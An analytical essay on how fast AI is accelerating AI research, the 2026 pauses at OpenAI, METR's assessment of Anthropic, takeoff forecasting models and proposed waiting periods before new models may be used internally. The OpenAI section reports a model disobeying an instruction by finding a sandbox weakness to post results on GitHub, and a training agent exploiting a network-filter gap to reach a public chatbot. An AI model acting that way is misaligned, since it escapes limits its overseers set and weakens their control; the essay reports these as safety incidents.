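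Developers can only get some evidence by using a model internally. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer meets this threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. A benchmark can help predict how much a model will speed up research, but the company can only observe the effect after its researchers have worked with the model for a while.

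The judgment can also take months. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described the gain from AI as large but short of a doubling in research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. The private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and described it as plausible that the company had passed that level. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

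METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. If a developer could not use any model in research until an outside group had reached such a conclusion, the delay would be far longer than 14 days.

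### When safety work stopped the cycle at OpenAI

In OpenAI's three halts, safety work did hold up research. The first was the pause in internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model was useful for AI research. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. Other contestants then used the method in a series of record-breaking entries.

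They knew about it only because the model had ignored an instruction to post its results nowhere but Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Staff added tests and monitoring, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. They then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, to check that the new safeguards worked. By July 20, OpenAI had been allowing limited access again for several weeks.

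In August, OpenAI described the second halt, a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It used the time to strengthen and red-team its research environments and to expand its monitoring of them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had given no date for resuming it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the start of the halt to July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

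The third was the broadest. On September 20, an agent in a training run was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and done more red-teaming, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

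OpenAI dates this pause from September 20 to October 1, or 11 days, but the full stop was probably shorter. Condon reports that the company decided on the full stop hours after a September 25 disclosure about agents behaving unexpectedly on US government websites. If so, most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

Because the pause covered tool use, staff could not use the most capable models as research agents. It also stopped evaluations, so testing these models was delayed along with training them. According to OpenAI, its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. If other runs depended on the same network controls, the assumption was no longer safe for them either, which may explain why one incident had such wide effects.

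The August and September halts lasted 25 days in total. If all of OpenAI's research had stopped both times, the company would have lost about 7% of a year's research. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the August halt covered only some reinforcement learning and staff could use less capable models in September. This excludes the pause in internal use and the longer delay to the largest run, which could have delayed research more than either halt.

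OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong, not to wait for routine evaluations to finish, which makes such delays hard to predict. The company told reporters in September that it expected to have to pause again. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system could let OpenAI stop individual jobs faster, but the company would still have to find and fix the cause, and a flaw common to many jobs could still force a widespread halt.

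A developer that pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. The company proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards work before building models beyond certain capability levels. Under shared rules, each developer could stop for safety work knowing that its rivals faced the same requirement.

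### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of research inside a developer comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

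METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Using AECI alone, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, much of the apparent acceleration would not be real.

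Including unreleased models makes the acceleration in AI progress clearer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. An outsider who relied on public releases would therefore have noticed the acceleration later, or might have missed it.

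METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it considers this very uncertain. Other causes probably contributed more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal where it had relied on redacted evidence. It notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an unredacted report might not have been conclusive.

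Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how carefully METR considered delays from evaluation, or how long it thought those delays were.

If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic's research has sped up despite its testing, though testing could still have reduced the speed-up. Without any checks before internal use, progress might have been only slightly more than twice as fast as before, or three times as fast. Measuring the difference would require the dates when each model was ready and when staff could first use it, and an estimate of how much it helped them.

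### How much of the speed-up comes from testing more ideas

AI probably makes Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive, because their ideas still have to be tested. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the difference in three steps:

1. Models improve partly through better methods and partly through larger training runs. If each had contributed half of past progress, and training runs kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
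2. Researchers need compute to test new methods. If research labor and compute for experiments matter equally, and the compute does not increase, finding better methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. For Cotra's range, the answer is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times.

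Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, surprisingly close to Cotra's calculation. Self-reports are weak evidence, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, but it illustrates how much testing ideas may already be holding back progress. In the calculation's second step, researchers who work nine times as fast find better methods only three times as fast, because each idea still needs compute.

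Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that compute for experiments stayed the same. When AI gives researchers many more ideas, compute to test them becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong reason to provide more. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

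The exponents describe how much each input contributes. If only labor increases, it has to grow by a factor of about 7.4 to triple the rate of software progress, since 7.4^0.55 is roughly 3. If compute for experiments grows in the same proportion as labor, tripling both is enough, so AI needs to make researchers only three times as productive.

When both inputs grow in proportion, the formula assigns 55% of the gain to labor and 45% to compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, so AI's direct help to researchers accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and additional research compute for 36%. The remaining 20% is unexplained. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this breakdown, because by research compute Tadepalli means the chips that run experiments, not those used for full training runs.

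Comments from Anthropic's staff give the argument some support. One researcher said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code. Another mentioned trying many more experiments at once.

But Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes that more compute is always available at the same cost, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If extra compute became about 2.5 times as expensive each time the company doubled its use, Anthropic would have added much less, and AI's share would return to 80%. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research. But that would explain METR's figure only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to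 believe.

METR's estimate of 80% and Tadepalli's of 44% may differ partly because they measure different things. If Anthropic added compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI was the original cause of the whole increase, and METR's estimate could be right in that sense. Tadepalli's could also be right as an estimate of what AI would have achieved without the additional chips.

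Tadepalli's view suggests that Anthropic avoided a testing bottleneck by paying for more experiments. It can keep doing so only while it can get more chips, and extra chips do little to shorten an experiment whose steps must run in sequence. Tadepalli concludes that governments could effectively slow AI development by limiting research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers allocate their compute. If the published figures separated experiments from full training runs, outsiders could check how much the compute for testing ideas had grown.

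## Forecasting models that leave evaluation time out

Takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research. The models below have inputs for research labor and compute, but most have no input for the time researchers spend waiting for test results. Those models either treat tests as a use of compute or leave them out.

### Labor and compute without time

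Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, is the simplest of these models. It assumes that the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the labor and the same compute, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). To make progress ten times as fast without more compute, a developer would need about 66 times the labor.

The formula counts evaluation runs as compute. If a developer moves a tenth of its research compute to extra safety tests that don't help with research, 0.9 of the original amount remains, and 0.9^0.45 is about 0.95, so progress slows by about 5%. The formula gives the same rate of progress whether a test that needs 1,000 GPU-hours runs on 1,000 chips for an hour or on one chip for six weeks, even if the whole team has to wait for the results.

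METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, adds automation to the same two inputs:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is software efficiency, roughly how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute matter, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. When AI can do three quarters of the tasks instead of half, each remaining task gets twice as many people.

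Kwa assumes that a task never delays other tasks once AI can do it, because AI works much faster than people or does many tasks at once. This is reasonable for writing code, but it also means that an automated benchmark causes no delay, even if it takes 24 hours. A check that only people can do still slows progress in this model.

Kwa also gives labor a smaller role than Greenblatt does. Labor's exponent is 12% to 35% of the sum of the labor and compute exponents, compared with 55% in Greenblatt's model. If the exponents add up to 1, ten times the labor makes progress only 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast, so compute for experiments limits progress much more than it does in Greenblatt's model.

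### When progress accelerates in Forethought's model

Forethought explains its condition for a software intelligence explosion with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough discoveries to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes fewer than four papers, because the two systems then finish it in under two months, and slows down if it takes more. Three papers would take them a month and a half, and six would take three months.

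In the full model, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, the research organization Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Those figures come from years when compute was growing quickly. For AI research on a fixed stock of chips, Forethought's best guess is 0.5 to 2.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this condition into a forecast. Leaving out some constants, their equations are

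dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

R is the total research input, made up of AI labor L and compute for experiments C, and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Since AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to S, while C stays fixed. Substituting this into the equations makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). Growth speeds up if λα is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λα/β is above 1.

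Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which makes r equal to 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before (a factor of 2^(−0.05)). Progress accelerates slowly at first, then slows as software approaches its limits and r falls.

Much of the forecast speed comes from the model's starting assumptions. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes this eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. At eight times the speed, the first doubling takes about 11 days. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

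This model accounts for the testing of research ideas only through C. It deliberately omits tests before internal use, because the scenario rules out pauses to help people understand new developments, make development safe or assess legal risks. The model therefore forecasts how fast progress could go if developers never stopped for such checks.

The starting speed may still allow for some waiting. It is based partly on estimates from the five researchers whom Forethought interviewed. When asked about the overall effect of automation, they gave answers that implied software progress would be about 10 times faster. When they estimated separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. One possible reason for the gap is that people allow for delays when they think about the whole process but forget them when they think about its parts.

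### Whether more labor can make up for scarce compute

In the formulas so far, enough extra labor can speed up research without limit. Skeptics doubt this because research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), which shares an author with Forethought's original report, responds to this objection.

The dispute is about a standard formula from economics. With equal weight on labor and compute, the speed of progress is

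Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily labor can replace compute. If ρ is 0, the formula turns into the kind that Greenblatt uses, with both exponents at 0.5. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting speed, however many researchers join.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
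| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No maximum |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI research to six times its present speed. Other economic estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15. One counterargument is that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research because the studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Labor per machine also varied by only about a factor of two in the data, but it would rise by many orders of magnitude in an intelligence explosion.

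A more specific reply is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Skeptics can respond that only experiments close to full size matter, and that better algorithms don't make more of those possible. But the largest training runs have grown so much that the world can now run far fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, and progress has not slowed.

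A commenter on the post points out that the formula should also work in reverse. If today's researchers had only an abacus, then at the value Epoch cited, modern chips would speed up their work just a few times over, which is absurd.

The post estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would make compute a serious limit only late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The replies to the factory comparison are good, but they don't establish the value of ρ.

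Both sides are arguing about the quantity of chips, but a time limit could take effect first. With a ρ of −0.2, the maximum 32-fold speedup would shorten a three-month doubling to about three days. If each doubling required a ten-day test, progress could not get near that maximum, even with plenty of chips.

### Retraining as a delay in each cycle

Of the steps that forecasters have modeled, training a new model from scratch most resembles a test that takes a fixed time. New algorithms can't improve AI researchers until someone trains a model with them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this matters, using two methods that give quite different answers.

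The first method is a short calculation, which assumes that without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training the model, so doubling the pace requires halving the time each step takes. The developer can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a better one on the same compute. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

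The second method is a spreadsheet that starts on the day AI fully automates AI research, with software already improving about ten times faster than today. The table gives the number of months until AI capability becomes infinite in the spreadsheet. In reality, progress would reach some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
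|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. This is because automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes as long as it does today. The short calculation gives a much smaller delay because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up.

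Retraining delays the explosion in both cases but never stops it, because training keeps getting shorter. Some tests could get shorter too. By Davidson and Houlden's rule of thumb, doubling training efficiency also cuts the compute needed to run a model by about 30%, so an automated test would need less compute. But efficiency gains can't shorten a waiting period that the rules set at 14 days, or a month-long study of how a model behaves in real use. The short calculation would not work for these, because one of the steps could not be halved.

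Adding retraining to Davidson and Houlden's forecast barely changed the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year, which was 57% with retraining and 56% without. They use the short calculation, so training time shrinks whenever progress speeds up. The same rule lets training runs get longer when progress slows, which reduces the later slowdown and may explain why the chance did not fall. The small effect is a result of that rule, so it is not evidence that a fixed wait would matter as little.

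### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes more of the research process and divides its forecast into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself without people.

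All three stages use the same equations. The central ones are

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1 − β)

Experiment throughput combines coding labor with compute for experiments, using the same type of formula as in the dispute over ρ. According to METR, the median value of ρ in the model is −0.15, so more coding labor helps less and less when compute is scarce. Better taste gets around this limit, because a team that chooses better experiments learns more from each one. (Bodkin's variant splits taste further, into judging what will work at large scale and judging what has real value.)

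*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the model's coding forecast in August 2026 by adding a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift is 2 today, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

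The August version also started to simulate the training run of the leading model. Before that, a better algorithm could help with research as soon as it existed. Now a developer has to train a model with it first, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In a footnote on its site, the AI Futures Project gives retraining time as an example of a step the forecasting model had left out, and warns that there may be others.

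The model may well leave out evaluation time. Neither the 2025 overview of the three stages nor the August list of changes mentions a testing step or a delay before internal use. elifland and romeo added such a delay as a rule when they wanted to study it, which also suggests that the ordinary forecast has none. Experiments use up compute in the model, but doubling research taste doubles progress, even when each experiment takes as many days as before and the next one depends on its result.

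Halstead makes a rough allowance for steps the model leaves out. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he gives each simulated run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum on takeoff, measured from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, to cover unknown steps that have to happen one after another. Safety tests could be among these steps, but neither the 25% nor the six months comes from data on testing.

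The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from government intervention, for example. The forecasts therefore presumably exclude time spent on safety tests that a developer could technically skip.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November greatly changed the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They kept the existing model but selected only the simulated runs that matched the new figure, and the median date for a SAR in those runs was February 2027. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later, because this implied slower growth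 between May and November.

After also considering simpler methods, all the forecasters expected a SAR in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Selecting runs this way corrects the model's current speed but does not add any missing steps.

### Dividing work and putting it back together

Trammell's July 2026 argument for Epoch AI comes closest to including evaluation time. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once, and calls the tools and methods that raise this limit "parallelization technology". Effective research input is then the number of researchers available or this limit, whichever is smaller. If a developer can coordinate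 only 10,000 AI researchers, adding another 90,000 achieves nothing until its methods improve.

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, and probably repeat this several times. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once.

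This limit includes at least some checking. AI researchers have to learn from each other's results and combine their work, and someone has to check which results are right before others build on them. The limit also includes experiments whose computations must run in sequence. Trammell does not discuss safety tests before internal use. Better tools might shorten those tests too, but no simulator or coordination method would shorten a legally required wait.

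What happens after automation depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but does not keep accelerating it.

Nobody has measured this rate for AI research. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Past growth is a poor substitute for this test because he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. With automation, coordination could become the bigger constraint.

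### How much the omission matters

Leaving out evaluation time matters little when tests, like many benchmark runs, can run alongside other research and finish sooner with more chips. Such tests mostly just use up compute. In Greenblatt's formula, for example, moving a tenth of the chips to safety tests slowed progress by about 5%. Leaving out evaluation time matters much more when the next research step has to wait for a test to finish.

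Historical data partly make up for leaving out evaluation time. Forethought estimated r, and Davidson and Houlden estimated the recent doubling time, using data from years when researchers waited for experiments and developers tested their models, so the measured pace already includes that time. The omission becomes a problem when a forecasting model multiplies that pace, because it then speeds up the tests along with everything else.

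Suppose developers used to take 12 months to produce each new generation of models, including one month of tests that held up all other work. If the whole process becomes eight times faster, the cycle takes six and a half weeks, including just under four days of tests. If the tests still take a month and only the other work speeds up, the cycle takes almost two and a half months, which is about five times faster than before. If the other work speeds up by 32 times, Davidson and Houlden's upper figure, the cycle becomes about nine times faster. Ignoring a fixed testing time therefore distorts the fastest forecasts most.

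A wait that only keeps new models out of research slows progress less, and how much less depends on how much extra AI labor speeds up research. The delay equation given earlier assumes that research with models one doubling behind runs at half speed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the AI labor speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.3, or about 1.2, so the same lag leaves research at about 81% of full speed. Adding a 60-day wait to their median starting point would lengthen the first doublings from 11 days to roughly 21. Progress would be about half as fast as in their forecast, but still more than four times the recent pace.

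The November forecast uses much newer data than the older estimates but has the same weakness. Anthropic's measured speed-up already reflects the tests that the company ran in 2026, including any that delayed internal use. The February 2027 date therefore allows for testing as it was in 2026. That date would be too early if tests took just as long, or longer, while the rest of the research sped up.

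## How far a fixed waiting period would slow progress

Most takeoff models include no delay for testing, partly because nobody knows how long future tests will take. A law or company policy sets the length of a mandatory waiting period, so forecasters can add it to a takeoff model and calculate the effect. Two groups did this in early December 2026. Their results suggest that keeping each new model out of AI research for 60 days would delay the most advanced AI by about four months.

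The proposals restrict a developer's own use of its models because delaying only the public release would do little to slow research. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use.

### What each proposal would block

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Developers have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor might do the same. The proposal would set a limit between these extremes by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier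 models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter waiting period. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can still use the model, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), which also reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

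annawang would start with 10 days and possibly rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. Some might appear only when many copies work together, or when one copy works on a long task. The clock starts when the developer files a checkpoint's fingerprint, or hash, with an auditor. The limit to safety testing blocks more than Anthropic's rule, under which an engineer could presumably use a new model on its first day to fix a bug in a customer app. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

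The AI Futures Project proposes the longest wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If such a rule took effect overnight, developers would have to go back to their models from nine months before, whereas the other proposals mainly affect new models.

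| Proposal | Length of wait | What starts the clock | What the developer may not do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for legislation | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training | Use the new model to improve future frontier models | Research with older models |
| Anthropic, voluntary | 14 days | End of training | Use the new model for capability research | Safety and security work with the new model; research with older models |
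| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing the checkpoint's hash | Use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing | Further training of the same weights; research with older models |
| Lifland and colleagues | About nine months | End of training | Use the new model for AI research | Research with models at least nine months old |

### What the forecasts show

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, as did Gould and Bostock. Lifland assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a developer's models, and called this generous. The table shows estimates of how much later each milestone would arrive. Lifland's estimates are for full automation of AI research (SAR) and of nearly all white-collar work (TED-AI), and Gould and Bostock's is for superintelligence.

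| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the delay in any one simulated future could be much shorter or longer.

The two sets of results agree well, and the delay grows with each later milestone. But both sets come from the same takeoff model, so neither independently confirms the other. If the model overstates how much improvements in AI speed up research, it will probably overstate all of these delays.

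Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Using the takeoff model, Lifland estimated that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is probably this short because research continues during the pause, so the run can use six more weeks of improved methods, which make up for most of the lost time.

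### Why the total is only a few waits long

A fixed waiting period delays progress with every generation of models, so the total delay can exceed one waiting period. It is still far shorter than if research stopped completely during each wait, because research can continue with older models.

The delay equation given earlier, D = D₀ × 2^(L/D), puts a limit on the total. Here D₀ and D are the times that research speed takes to double without and with a wait of length L. Rearranging the equation shows how much time the wait adds to one doubling:

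D − D₀ = D × (1 − e^(−0.69L/D))

Since 1 − e^(−x) is less than x for any positive x, the added time is always less than 0.69 × L. A 60-day wait therefore adds less than 42 days to each doubling, whether the doubling would otherwise take a year or a week.

Suppose that better models eventually make research M times faster than it was when the rule began. M is 2 after one doubling, 4 after two and 8 after three. Adding up the doublings gives

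total delay < L × ln M

where ln is the natural logarithm. The limit still applies if the doublings get shorter over time, as long as research never slows down and developers can keep using the models they already had. For a nine-month rule that takes effect overnight, M has to include the speed-up from the nine months before the rule.

| How much better models speed up research (M) | Most that a 14-day wait can add | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
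|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 days | 42 days | 62 days | 6 months |
| 10 times | 32 days | 138 days | 207 days | 21 months |
| 100 times | 64 days | 276 days | 414 days | 41 months |
| 1,000 times | 97 days | 414 days | 622 days | 62 months |

The AI Futures model is more complicated than this equation, but its results follow the same pattern. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay, about 2.6 times the wait. Under the equation, a delay that long is possible only if better models make research at least 14 times faster before superintelligence arrives. With a 14-fold speed-up, a 60-day wait could add at most 159 days, and Gould and Bostock estimate 126.

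The longer wait falls further below its limit because the slowdown from using an old model levels off as the model falls further behind. If the newest model would make research 10 times faster than the one in use, the developer is losing 90% of the possible speed, and a larger gap could remove only the remaining 10%. If research speed would otherwise double every six months, a nine-month wait lengthens each doubling to about 10.7 months, and a tenfold speed-up arrives about 16 months late, compared with the limit of 21 months in the table.

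Amodei argued in his first essay on pacing, published in September, that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay progress that long. The formula gives the same result unless better models speed up research enormously. With a tenfold speed-up, even one extra year would require a wait of more than five months.

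### How a limit on compute compares

Dean and Larsen propose slowing research by limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. This is nearly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, though the two estimates are for different events. Dean and Larsen also write for the AI Futures Project, so the comparison depends heavily on one group's view of how AI research works.

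A rough calculation suggests a delay of a year is plausible. In an example from the proposal, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, so a 15% cap would leave that research with less than a quarter of its previous compute. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would fall to about 52% of its earlier speed if the cap reduced only the compute for experiments. But the cap also covers the compute that runs AI researchers. If AI did all the research, both inputs to the formula would shrink, and progress would fall to about 23% of its earlier speed. The cap would add a year if the explosion would have been between four and thirteen months away without it, depending on how much of the research AI was doing.

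A cap slows research from its first day, so it adds more time when there is further to go. A waiting period slows research only a little while each new model is slightly more useful than the last, and more once each is much more useful. Late in a very fast takeoff, a cap might add little time. If the remaining progress would take ten days, halving its speed would add only ten more, but a 60-day wait would prevent any model trained during those days from helping to build the next one.

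A cap defined as a share of compute also allows more research as a company buys more chips. If its total compute doubles, the same 15% supports twice as many experiments. A waiting period doesn't weaken in this way, but it lets the company use as much compute as it likes for research with older models.

The share could be set much lower. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies might have to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research with published code and results, leaving 5% for everything else. They recommend either setting compute shares or limiting the age of the models that do research, but not both. They also list a pause on improving frontier models, as a stopgap, and a limit on the risk that each company may create. They consider the risk limit best in principle, but it would take longer to prepare and would depend on subjective judgments.

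Both a cap and a waiting period let companies keep earning money from existing models. Under a cap, they could move chips from research to serving customers, while a waiting period might not require them to move any. Dean and Larsen say that even the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up a more lasting system.

### Whether a short wait is worth having

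Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, and all progress halts during each wait, the six waits would delay that model by only 84 days. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic, since there may be fewer generations left.

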